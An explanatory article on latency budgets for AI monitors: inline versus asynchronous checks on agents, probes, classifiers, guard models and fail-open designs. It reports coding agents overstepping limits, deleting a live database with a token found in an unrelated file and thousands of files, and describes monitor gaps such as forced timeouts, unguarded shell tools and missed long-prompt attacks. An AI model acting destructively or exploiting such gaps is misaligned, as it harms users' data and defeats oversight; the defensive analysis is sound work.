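# Latency budgets for real-time AI monitoring: which checks can block and which must run afterwards

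## Checks that block and checks that report afterwards

AI monitoring means checking what an AI system reads, writes or does while people are using it. The monitor may be a fixed rule, a second AI model or a person. Each takes time to reach a verdict, so someone has to decide whether the AI system waits for the verdict or carries on. This decision matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to change files, send messages or spend money.

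On April 24, 2026, one such agent was about to delete a database. It was Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a credential problem in a staging environment (a test version of the software) and set out to fix it by deleting some stored data. It found an API token (a string of characters that lets one program act on another service) in an unrelated file. The token let it send a deletion request to Railway, the company's cloud host. The storage it was about to delete held PocketOS's live customer data.

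An inline check must return a verdict before an action goes ahead. Suppose an agent is about to send a request that would delete a database. A simple rule could search the request for the word "delete". A second model could compare the request with the user's instructions and find that nobody had asked for a deletion. A person could read it and refuse. Each of these checks would prevent the deletion, but the agent would have to wait milliseconds, seconds or minutes for the verdict.

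An asynchronous check runs alongside the action or after it, and the agent does not wait for the result. Here, even a perfect verdict one second after the request was sent would have come too late. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, that the company's API ran such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them. One request did all the damage, so there was no later request to intercept. The check could still have raised an alarm, cancelled the token and stopped the agent, which would have had some value because, as Abdelwahab observes, agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse. Railway later restored the data, but according to the founder, PocketOS's customers had already lost reservations.

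An asynchronous check can do more when a deletion takes longer. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*). While rebuilding a testing environment, the agent treated junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). If it deleted files at an even pace, about 470 a second, a check that stopped it after ten seconds would have saved roughly nine files in ten. The detection delay in that case is ten seconds, measured from the first harmful act to the moment the system stops. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The deletion also ruined the project's record of earlier versions,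 and a stop after ten seconds might not have prevented that.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its interface so that every deletion takes effect only after 48 hours. If an agent sent the same request today, an asynchronous check would have two days to catch it. Whether a check has to block therefore depends on both how dangerous the command is and when the harm can no longer be undone.

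### How a model writes and an agent acts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one at a time, and software translates these back into text. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model cannot write the end of an answer first.

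Because tokens arrive one by one, an application can stream the text, showing it while the model is still writing. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to generate, but with streaming the user can start reading almost at once. If a check needs the complete answer before release, the user must wait at least 12 seconds, however fast the check is.

An agent runs the model in a loop. Instead of a final answer, the model may produce a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a shell command to run. A surrounding program, often called the harness, runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request.

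Every inline check on actions in this loop runs after the model writes a command and before the harness executes it, while the command is only text and does no harm. The prompt grows with each round because the harness adds results to it, so a monitor that rereads the whole history has more to read each time. Codex keeps the old prompt unchanged at the start of the new one, so the server can reuse earlier computation (prompt caching). A monitor can save work the same way if new material is only added to the end of its input.

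### Where a check can go

A check can run at five points in the loop: on the prompt, during generation, before a tool call, on a tool's result, and after the session.

A check on the prompt can reject a forbidden request before the model starts processing it. It does little to stop an agent that goes wrong in the middle of an ordinary task, as PocketOS's agent did. It also doesn't always block the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a default setting in which the check and the agent start together. This keeps delay low, but the agent may already have run tools by the time the check flags a problem. A developer who wants the check to finish first has to turn off parallel mode.

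During generation, a check works on pieces of the answer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In synchronous mode, the service holds back one or more chunks of text until it has scanned them. With the speeds above and chunks of 50 tokens, the user waits one second for the first words, plus the scan time. If the check needs the full answer, the wait is 12 seconds plus the scan time. In asynchronous mode, the service sends every chunk immediately and scans in the background. If the scan finds something inappropriate, the service blocks later chunks, but the user may have already read the earlier ones. AWS doesn't offer masking of sensitive information in this mode, presumably because the text may already be on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends immediate streaming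 only for low-risk applications where speed matters.

Small pieces are harder to judge than whole answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks in which the user makes the model write about dangerous chemicals under harmless names, so that the answer looks innocent by itself. The paper's remedy is a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. It checks the prompt first and then the answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the preceding conversation. Activation probes, which read a model's internal numerical states, and guard models, which are separate models trained to judge text, can both do these checks.

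The check before a tool call could have saved PocketOS's database. In Claude Code, a developer can attach a script, which Anthropic calls a hook, that runs before a command does. One worked example looks for `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The harness starts the script only if the tool is the shell and the command begins with `rm`. The script then searches the full text for `rm -rf` and returns a denial if it finds it. The harness blocks the command and passes the reason to the model.

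Such a script adds almost no delay, but it would have let the PocketOS request through, because the agent used `curl`, a general program for contacting web addresses, and its command contained no `rm`. A more thorough check has to work out what a command would do and whether the user wanted it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that does this before each risky action. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a software project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them. The command fitted the request, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode is designed to block such a command, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. To judge a case like this, the monitor has to read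 the conversation, which takes longer than searching for a forbidden word.

A person can also be an inline check for work that can wait. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how an agent's run pauses at a sensitive tool call, saves its state and resumes after someone approves or rejects the action, possibly much later.

A check "before every tool call" may not cover every tool. In the toolkit that OpenAI documents, the automatic checks on tool calls apply to functions that the developer has defined, but not to several built-in tools. One of these runs shell commands, which makes it the most likely route for a destructive command. Developers have to guard those tools by other means.

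A check on a tool's result can't stop the action that produced it, but it can still protect the next step. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In auto mode, an inline scan examines each result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt at hijacking. Other checks at this point only keep records, such as Anthropic's example of logging all file changes.

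A monitor that runs after the session can spend minutes or hours reading the full record and can connect steps that look harmless individually. It can't prevent anything in that session, but it can lead to repairs and improve the checks that block. The real cases Anthropic used to test its auto mode classifier were actions that employees had refused at the time and actions that were discovered only afterwards.

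### Delay, computation and error

Latency is the time between a request and its response. For a monitor, the latency that matters is the delay it adds, and the latency budget is the longest delay a check may add before the output or action has to go ahead. An average can hide the few requests that usually take far longer than the rest, so engineers quote the tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests, as a percentile. If the 99th percentile (p99) is two seconds, 99 requests in 100 finish within two seconds and one takes longer.

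Throughput is the number of requests a system completes in a given time. It differs from latency, but when requests arrive faster than the system can complete them, they queue and are delayed. For example, if a monitor needs a tenth of a second per case and can complete 50 cases a second, but 60 arrive every second, the queue grows by ten a second. After a minute, 600 cases are waiting, and a new case waits 12 seconds for a check that still takes a tenth of a second.

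Compute overhead is the extra computation a monitor uses, as a share of the computation it monitors. It is easy to confuse with added delay, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a model needs four seconds on one chip to write a tool call, and compare three checks, with invented figures:

| Check | Extra chip time | Compute overhead | Added delay | Can it stop the command? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
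| Before the command runs, the harness queries a permissions database on another continent | 0.001 s | 0.025% | 0.8 s | Yes |
| After the command runs, a large model reviews the transcript | 4 s | 100% | None | No |
| While the main model writes, a large model on another chip examines the prompt, and the harness holds the command until both finish | 3 s | 75% | None | Yes, but judging by the prompt alone |

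The database query uses almost no computation but is slow because the message has to travel. The review afterwards doubles the computing bill, but the user never notices it. The parallel check in the table adds no delay because it finishes before the model does. If it had taken six seconds instead of three, it would have added two seconds of delay. In general, if the model takes time *L* and the check takes time *C*, running one after the other takes *L* + *C*, while running them together and holding the result until both finish takes the longer of *L* and *C*. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, documents this parallel arrangement for its own product.

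A monitor has to be accurate as well as fast. Anthropic defines its classifier's false positive rate as the fraction of harmless actions it blocks, and the false negative rate as the fraction of dangerous actions it lets through. The same definitions apply to checks that only raise an alarm. Because the false positive rate is a fraction of harmless actions, not of alarms, most alarms can be false even when the rate is low. If a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20% checks 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, it flags about 100 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, and misses two. Each of the 100 false alarms interrupts somebody's work if the check is inline, or takes up a reviewer's time if it is asynchronous. In live use nobody knows the true label of every case, so developers often report a simpler figure. Cunningham and colleagues, for example,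 report the refusal rate, which is the share of all traffic that the system refuses. When nearly all traffic is harmless, this is close to the false positive rate.

### The same conflict in electronic trading

Financial markets have faced a version of this problem. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity of something, such as a company's shares, often with a price limit. Brokers are firms that send clients' orders to an exchange, a marketplace that matches buy orders with sell orders. Computers now generate and send many of these orders without a person looking at each one.

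Many exchanges rank orders first by price and then by time of arrival. When news changes what a share is worth, several firms may try to trade against the same outdated offer, and the first order to arrive takes it. A firm whose order arrives a few microseconds (millionths of a second) later may get nothing. Checking an order before sending it adds delay, so firms have a commercial reason to shorten or skip the check. But a mistaken order can trade just as quickly as a sound one, and the firm usually cannot reverse the trade.

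Regulators nevertheless came to require automated checks on orders before they reach the exchange, and firms had to run these checks in very little time. The history of trading therefore shows what fast checks can do, how firms behave when checking loses them business, and what happens when checks are missing or test the wrong thing, as at Knight Capital in 2012. An AI agent's commands are harder to check than orders. An order has a few fixed fields, and a computer can compare a quantity with a maximum almost instantly, but a command can be any text and its meaning may depend on a long conversation. In both cases, designers must decide how much checking fits into the time an action can wait, and which harms a later check can still contain.

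## How much time a check can take

The latency budget of an inline check is how long an output or action can wait before the user gives up, the application stops working properly or a competitor gets there first. An asynchronous check has no such limit, but its verdict becomes less useful as damage builds up after something harmful has gone out.

### How long release can wait

Live speech leaves very little time for a check. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the usual gap between two speakers at about 200 milliseconds, although producing speech takes more than 600. People can reply this quickly because they plan their reply while the other person is still talking. Voice agents are slower. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for spoken agents, systems from Google and OpenAI took about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds to respond.

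Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, found longer waits. They played recordings of a trucking company's side of a price negotiation to three voice agents and timed the silence a listener would hear. The median wait was 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the system, and one response in twenty took longer than about 4.6 to 4.8 seconds. The agents were meant to run an inline check, submitting each price to a tool that compared it with the client's maximum before they said it aloud. Responses that used this or another tool took 0.9 to 1.1 seconds longer at the median. Comparing two numbers takes a computer almost no time, so most of the extra time probably came from the additional pass through the language model. The caller was a program, so the experiment doesn't show how long a person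 would stay on the line.

Readers of streamed text seem to tolerate much longer waits. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each answer while they worked on writing or advice tasks. The wait did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent or how often they copied text. Those who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.8 out of 7, against 6.1 in the other two groups), although the same model wrote all of them. These results fit poorly with an old rule of thumb in interface design that attention drifts after about ten seconds. But the participants were paid to finish and had no rival product to switch to, so the study is weak evidence about how many customers a slow service would lose.

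Coding agents work for longer between messages from the user. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. The median request took 38 seconds and the average 4.3 minutes, because a few ran for very long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a similar median for Claude Code, about 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. An extra second hardly matters on this scale, but users do get impatient. In a sample of 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, 17% fell into a category that covers the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much.

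Nobody is waiting for an agent that runs overnight, so its checks can take longer. In the experiments in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents ran for 30 hours at a time. A thousand one-second checks would take less than 1% of such a run. But a check that needs a person's approval could stop the agent at midnight and leave it idle until morning.

Stock exchange orders are at the opposite extreme. Their budgets are in microseconds, and the one-second check that a programmer barely notices takes a million microseconds.

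### How fast harm grows

Once a harmful output or action has gone out, a simple formula gives the damage to expect:

*expected exposure = (rate of harm × detection delay) + harm complete at the first act*

Suppose a shopping agent misreads an instruction and buys a $40 item every ten seconds. The first purchase costs $40, and the harm then grows by $4 a second. A check that stops the agent after 30 seconds limits the exposure to $160, while one that takes five minutes allows $1,240. If the shop accepts returns, the lasting loss is smaller. When harm accumulates like this, a fast asynchronous check can prevent most of the harm that an inline check would.

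Now suppose the agent posts a patient's medical record on a public website. Nearly all the harm may be done as soon as someone reads it, so stopping the agent after one second instead of five minutes prevents very little of it. Only an inline check helps much. A leaked password falls between these cases. The password is exposed at once, but the damage starts when somebody uses it, and the owner can cancel it before then. If cancellation takes ten seconds and an attacker needs a minute to find the password, the late check prevents most of the harm.

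The detection delay in the formula is an average that has to include the incidents the check misses. If a monitor stops 90% of incidents after ten seconds and misses the other 10%, which run for an hour until a person notices, the average delay is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 369 seconds. Cutting the monitor's reaction time to one second lowers the average only to 361 seconds, but keeping the ten-second delay and catching 95% of incidents lowers it to 190 seconds. So when harm accumulates steadily and missed incidents run for a long time, a more accurate asynchronous check can be worth the extra seconds it takes.

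The formula also assumes a constant rate. If other programs copy an agent's mistake, or the agent starts more agents that repeat it, the rate rises, and multiplying the initial rate by the delay gives too low a figure.

It is hard to measure how often agents do something irreversible. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls made through its public interface, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 200 tool calls would contain one or two. The estimate is rough because Claude judged each call in isolation and some calls may have been simulations. It also doesn't distinguish a harmless email from a disastrous one.

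### Hiding the delay

Some checks take time without making anybody wait. A check on the prompt, for example, can run in parallel with the model. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex takes about three seconds at each step to produce its first token, so a one-second check on the material the model has just received would finish before there was any output to hold back. Popoca Moran and colleagues found a similar overlap in the phone agents. Speech recognition took about 0.23 seconds in the two systems where they could time it, but it added nothing to the wait because it ran while another component was detecting whether the caller had finished speaking.

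A check on the answer can't start until there is some text to read, so the application can hold back a short buffer. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and the application holds back the first 50, the user waits an extra 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 seconds for the answer to start, plus the time the check takes. If each check takes 0.2 seconds, the total added delay at the start is 0.7 seconds. The delay doesn't grow, because the model keeps writing during each check, and each check finishes before the next chunk is complete. An answer of 1,000 tokens, which the model finishes writing after 10 seconds, is fully on screen after 10.2, once the last chunk has been checked. An exchange classifier, which rereads the conversation with each new piece of the answer, can also run while the model writes the next chunk.

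This works only if checking a chunk takes less time than writing one. If each check took 0.7 seconds, every chunk would fall another 0.2 seconds behind, and the end of the same answer would arrive after 14.5 seconds. Many users might still not mind, since people read far more slowly than 100 tokens a second, and the delay they notice in text is the one before the first word.

The size of the buffer also affects the verdict. A larger unit of text allows a better judgement but delays the first word, according to *How do you apply a guardrail to a response*, a guide from the software vendor Akka. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next. According to the paper, checks on single tokens give unstable verdicts and many false alarms because one token carries so little meaning. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) judges each token, but it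 can wait for a set number of harmful tokens before it stops the model. A higher number makes a false stop less likely, but if the text goes straight to the user, it also lets more harmful words reach them before the stop.

Checks can have buffers of different sizes. *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering*, a patent document, gives the example of a profanity detector that needs five tokens and a factual-error detector that needs 20. If both must approve the text before release, the user waits for 20 tokens, or 0.2 seconds at the speed above. If the factual check runs after release, the wait falls to 0.05 seconds, but the system may have to delete a sentence that the user has already read.

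Released text can get quite far ahead of an asynchronous check. Microsoft offers a filter for streamed answers that adds no delay, but its warnings can lag by up to about 1,000 characters. That is roughly 250 tokens of English, or two and a half seconds of output at 100 tokens a second. When Microsoft (2023) introduced the filter, it warned that some harmful text might get through and allowed only approved customers to use it, but any customer can now turn it on.

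NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average of 0.55 seconds to the first token with streaming enabled, against 3.68 seconds without it. The test left on the `stream_first` option, which sends each 200-token chunk to the user before checking it, so the 0.55 seconds applies to an asynchronous check and not a blocking one. If the software had held the first chunk back, a model writing 100 tokens a second would have needed two seconds just to fill it. Developers can choose smaller chunks and turn the option off, since NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists both as settings.

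A voice agent can fill a wait by talking. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), the voice model Ultravox nearly always spoke a filler sentence such as "Let me check on that" before it used a tool. Its first word came early, after 3.9 seconds, but it called the tool only after speaking. It took 8.4 seconds to complete a task, compared with 4.3 seconds for the fastest system. Ultravox also interrupted the user 48% of the time.

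None of these methods does much to reduce the delay from checking an agent's tool calls. A monitor can read the earlier conversation in advance, but it can't judge a command before the model has finished writing it. The agent then needs the command's result before it can take the next step, so the delays add up. One second per check is realistic. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a language model that judged tool calls took 1.2 seconds on average. The guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent.

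A one-second check on every call adds 200 seconds when an agent makes 200 tool calls one after another. Few sessions have that many calls. Zhu and colleagues counted a median of 25 tool calls per session, which would add 25 seconds. One session in ten had more than 176 calls, and one in a hundred had more than 1,438, enough to add about 24 minutes. Checking calls in parallel would save little time, because the agents made only 1.2 calls per step on average.

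### Slow cases and queues

All these sums use a fixed time for each check. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the slowest cases took far longer than the average. For about 253,000 Codex tool calls, they measured the overhead, which includes starting the shell and waiting for approval but not running the call itself. The average was 1.11 seconds, but the median was only 0.13 seconds, and 90% of calls had less than a quarter of a second of overhead. The 99th percentile was ten seconds, possibly because some commands had to wait for a person or an automatic check to approve them.

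The average check time is the right number for estimating the total delay. At 1.11 seconds each, checks add 222 seconds to a run of 200 calls. But a latency budget limits every single check, and the average doesn't show how often a check will exceed it. The 99th percentile is more useful for that. If one check in a hundred takes longer than ten seconds, a run of 200 calls will contain two such waits on average. Assuming slow checks occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, compared with 22% in a session of 25 calls.

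Running several checks in parallel has a similar effect, because the action waits for the slowest. If each of five independent checks takes more than a second in 1% of cases, about 5% of actions will wait more than a second.

A monitor that is usually fast can still be very slow on some calls. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) tested a reviewer model that gives feedback on an agent's tool calls. On single calls, the reviewer raised the median time from 0.8 to 4.4 seconds and the 95th percentile from 3.5 to 22.1 seconds. Many calls would therefore have exceeded a five-second budget based on the median. In longer tasks of about 40 turns, the reviewer raised the average duration from 159 to 384 seconds.

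Queues are a common cause of slow checks. A queue can form even when the monitor is fast enough for the average load, because cases arrive irregularly. In the simplest model of a queue, a single monitor handles cases one at a time, the cases arrive at random, and the time each takes varies randomly around an average *S*. If the monitor is busy for a share *u* of the time, a case takes *S* ÷ (1 − *u*) on average from arrival to verdict. For a check that takes a tenth of a second on average, the model gives these times:

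| Share of time the monitor is busy | Average time to a verdict | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 80% | 0.5 s | 2.3 s |
| 90% | 1.0 s | 4.6 s |
| 95% | 2.0 s | 9.2 s |

When load rises from 90% to 95% of capacity, the monitor does only slightly more work, but every wait doubles. Real services spread the load over many machines, which shortens waits at a given level of use, but waits still rise steeply near full capacity. A monitor with a strict latency budget therefore needs spare capacity that is idle most of the time. Testing on a quiet system greatly underestimates the waits under heavy load. Load may also peak when the monitor matters most, since a malfunctioning system can act much faster than usual. Knight Capital's position monitor fell behind for this reason in 2012.

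Measured response time also depends on where the timer is. Two of the systems that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested logged response times 9% and 22% shorter than the listener experienced, mainly because the logs left out the time the audio spent travelling. A monitor's own log may also understate the delay, because its timer starts only when a case arrives. The harness waiting for the verdict is a better place for the timer.

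### When no verdict arrives

A monitor can crash, lose its connection, return something unreadable or take too long. The developer has to decide beforehand how long the application will wait and what it will do if it gets no verdict. A check is fail-open if the application then releases the output or action anyway, and fail-closed if it refuses. Even with the time limit set at the monitor's 99th-percentile latency, about one check in a hundred will time out, or about two in a run of 200 tool calls.

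Microsoft documents a fail-open design for the content filter in its Azure AI service. If the filter is down or doesn't finish in time, the request goes through without filtering. This keeps a fault in the filter from shutting down every application that depends on it. Most requests are harmless, so nearly all of those that go through unchecked do no damage. Blocking a request can also cause harm, for instance if it cuts off an agent halfway through moving a company's records between databases.

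By contrast, Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action if the classifier returns an error, times out or gives an unreadable answer, according to *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, an outside analysis by finisky. The analysis says the user can then be asked to approve the action by hand. Anthropic documents a similar fallback, in which Claude Code starts a session in manual mode if auto mode is unavailable. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that most individual and team plans would use the classifier by default, so this behavior affects many people.

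The main argument for fail-closed is that timeouts don't happen at random. Akka, which sells a fail-closed product, points out that a fail-open check stops working under heavy load, when it may be needed most. An attacker might also deliberately cause timeouts by flooding the monitor with requests or giving it an enormous file to read, and so get past a fail-open check without having to fool it.

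Even random timeouts can undo much of the benefit of an accurate monitor. If a monitor misses a share *m* of harmful cases and a share *t* of all cases time out, a fail-open system lets through *t* + (1 − *t*) × *m* of the harmful ones. With 1% of cases timing out, that share rises only from 20% to 20.8% for a mediocre monitor, but from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times as many, for an excellent one. A fail-closed system refuses the requests that time out instead. If it handles a million harmless requests a day, a 1% timeout rate means it refuses 10,000 of them.

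Which error is worse depends on how large the harm is and how soon it is complete. For a chatbot that might occasionally be rude, fail-open is reasonable because the harm is small and refusing would often interrupt users. For an action that does large and complete harm at the first act, such as deleting a database, refusing is usually safer. The same agent can follow both rules, for example if it may read a file without a verdict but not delete one. A developer who chooses fail-open should at least record which cases went unchecked. Microsoft's service attaches an error message to each unfiltered answer, so an asynchronous check can find and examine those answers.

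## What each kind of check costs in time and what it catches

How often a check runs out of time depends mainly on how it reaches a verdict. The fastest checks compare text with a fixed pattern and finish in under a millisecond. The slowest wait for a person to decide. Checks that use various kinds of model fall in between, and the slower ones among these do not reliably give better verdicts.

### Fixed rules

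A fixed rule compares text with a pattern written in advance, such as a forbidden command or a list of permitted web addresses. This is fast because the computer only scans the text and doesn't run a model. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used such a filter to look for signs of prompt injection and suspicious shell syntax, and it took less than a millisecond.

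Rules work well when the forbidden thing has an exact form, like a payment above a set amount. They miss whatever their author didn't think of, as the `rm -rf` rule would have missed the PocketOS deletion. Rules that grant permission can also allow far more than their author meant. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Allowing interpreters is nearly as broad as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Auto mode now sets these broad rules aside so that its classifier can check the commands.

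Even a filter that only handles easy cases can make detection worse. When Majhi and colleagues put one in front of a slower classifier, the filter decided 18% of the prompts itself and cut the average time from 49 to 32 ms, but the F1 score fell from 0.968 to 0.909. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The filter's own mistakes probably account for most of the drop.

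### Activation probes

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. An activation probe calculates a score from these lists. The simplest version is the linear probe, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define as follows:

*score* = (**w** · **x**₁ + **w** · **x**₂ + … + **w** · **x**ₙ) ÷ *n*

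Here **x**₁ to **x**ₙ are the states for the *n* tokens of a text, all from the same layer, and **w** is a list of weights, one for each number in a state. The dot means that the probe multiplies each weight by the matching number in the state and adds the results. If a state had only three numbers, **w** = (0.5, −1, 2) and **x** = (2, 1, 1) would give 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. The probe averages these values over all tokens and flags the text if the average is above a threshold.

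The weights come from labelled examples. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes one very simple method, which is to average the states for 100 harmful prompts and subtract the average for 100 harmless ones. The resulting weights point from "harmless" towards "harmful", so a prompt whose states lie in that direction gets a high score.

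A probe is fast because the monitored model has already done most of the computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a state has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token. The model needs about eight billion, roughly one per parameter, which is two million times as many. Llorente-Saguer measured an added delay of about 4 ms on a laptop graphics chip when the probe used a pass the model was already making. The probe's arithmetic takes far less time than that, so most of the 4 ms was probably spent extracting the states from the model. When the model had to read the prompt solely for the probe, the time rose to 26 ms. The models tested were small, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

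More elaborate probes can be just as quick. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer neural network to read the final state of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe ran in under 1 ms, while the model typically took 50 to 500 ms to generate text. Because the probe runs alongside the model and finishes first, it adds almost no delay for the user.

The best evidence on delay in a busy service comes from the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) by Ant Group's AI Security Lab, which describes a probe that scores every token for harmful content and likely factual errors. The lab tested it with 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers, and one to 32 simultaneous requests. At every load, the probe lengthened the time between tokens by less than 0.5%. When it also ran on the prompt, the first token arrived about 1 to 2% later.

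On standard test sets, SingProbe matched guard models that need far more computation. Its average F1 for judging answers was 0.873, compared with 0.860 for the best separate guard, which had eight billion parameters. For judging prompts, it scored 0.867, compared with 0.871 for the best guard. However, it judged prompts by averaging its scores over up to 512 tokens of the model's answer, which a check can't do if it has to decide before the first word appears.

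SingProbe also did worse when it ran on a weaker model. When a small model wrote its own answers instead of replaying prepared ones, the probe's F1 was 0.47, below the other three detectors in the test. With a larger model, it rose to 0.65, above all three. These numbers are rough because the labels came from a majority vote of the other detectors.

Probes can detect a problem before it appears in the text. The Ant Group researchers took 500 prompts, each with the harmless beginning of an answer, and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations became harmful where the probe's score at the end of the harmless part was lowest, compared with 43% where it was highest.

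The linear probe does badly on very long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, which can run to about a million tokens. It fails on these because it averages over the whole prompt. A suspicious sentence of 20 tokens changes the average of a 100-token prompt a lot, but it barely changes the average of a million-token prompt.

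To address this, they average over only ten tokens at a time, giving more weight to the most informative ones, and use the highest average as the score. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short texts. Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because they contain more harmless passages that could score high by chance. One variant that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Google DeepMind has since applied lessons from these experiments to the probes that protect the public versions of Gemini.

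A probe requires access to the model's states, so a company that rents a model through another firm's interface can't use one. A probe may also stop working when the developer updates the model. Llorente-Saguer fitted probes to early versions of four models and applied them to later versions trained to follow instructions. Three lost at most seven percentage points. The fourth, on Google's Gemma 3, caught only 18% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, while a new probe fitted to the later version caught 75%. A developer therefore has to test, and perhaps refit, a probe after each update. Since a probe reads only what the model has computed from its input, it can't detect a harm that depends on information the model doesn't have, such as which customers' data a storage volume holds.

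### Small text classifiers

Small text classifiers need only the text, so they can screen a prompt before any model reads it. The oldest kind counts the words and short phrases in a prompt and adds up their weights, which depend on how often each appeared in harmful and harmless training examples. A linear probe does nearly the same calculation on a model's internal states instead of word counts. Majhi and colleagues measured 3.4 ms for a word-counting classifier on an ordinary server without a GPU, and 49 ms for a classifier built from many small decision trees.

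The word-counting classifier and the decision trees both caught about 96% of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, when the test prompts came from the same nine collections as the training prompts. When the researchers trained on four collections and tested on the other five, the word-counting classifier caught 27%. It gives no weight to words that never occurred in training, so it has no basis for flagging an attack written in new vocabulary. The decision trees did no better, and 72% of the unfamiliar attacks got a confident verdict of "harmless". A cascade that passes only uncertain cases to the next check would let those attacks through.

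Small neural networks process words in context, which helps with unfamiliar phrasing. A classifier built from Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, took 48.5 ms on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. It caught 97% of the familiar attacks and 67% of the unfamiliar ones, much better than 27%.

Training a classifier for one domain can make it less accurate elsewhere. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) adapted a 322-million-parameter classifier to Chinese legal and compliance questions, where harmless questions often contain alarming words. Someone might ask, for example, whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a certain article of the law. Before the training, the classifier flagged 36% of such harmless questions. Afterwards it flagged one in 238 and judged 99% of all test questions correctly, but its accuracy on a general safety benchmark fell from 60% to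 57%. Mixing general examples into the training raised the benchmark accuracy to about 65% without reducing its accuracy on legal questions.

Chen's classifier took 21.8 ms on average on a Huawei AI chip and 23.4 ms at the 95th percentile. The two figures are close because the classifier runs in a single pass and doesn't generate text. An older word-based classifier on an ordinary processor took 38.9 ms and was less accurate. Its decision trees took only about 10 ms of that. Much of the rest was spent splitting the Chinese text into words and comparing it with stored examples, so the measured time for a check should include preparing its input.

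### Guard models

A guard model's verdict is a short piece of text such as "unsafe", often with the type of harm. The guard has to make its own pass over the prompt or answer, because each model learns its own way of representing text and the guard can't use the internal states of the model it monitors. A guard with eight billion parameters therefore repeats most of the text processing that an eight-billion-parameter assistant has just done.

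A guard model can read a text relatively fast because it processes all the tokens in parallel. Writing the verdict is slower because each token requires another pass through the model. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Llama Guard 3 wrote about three tokens and took 29 ms, while Roblox Guard, which gives a longer structured answer, wrote 54 tokens and took 244 ms.

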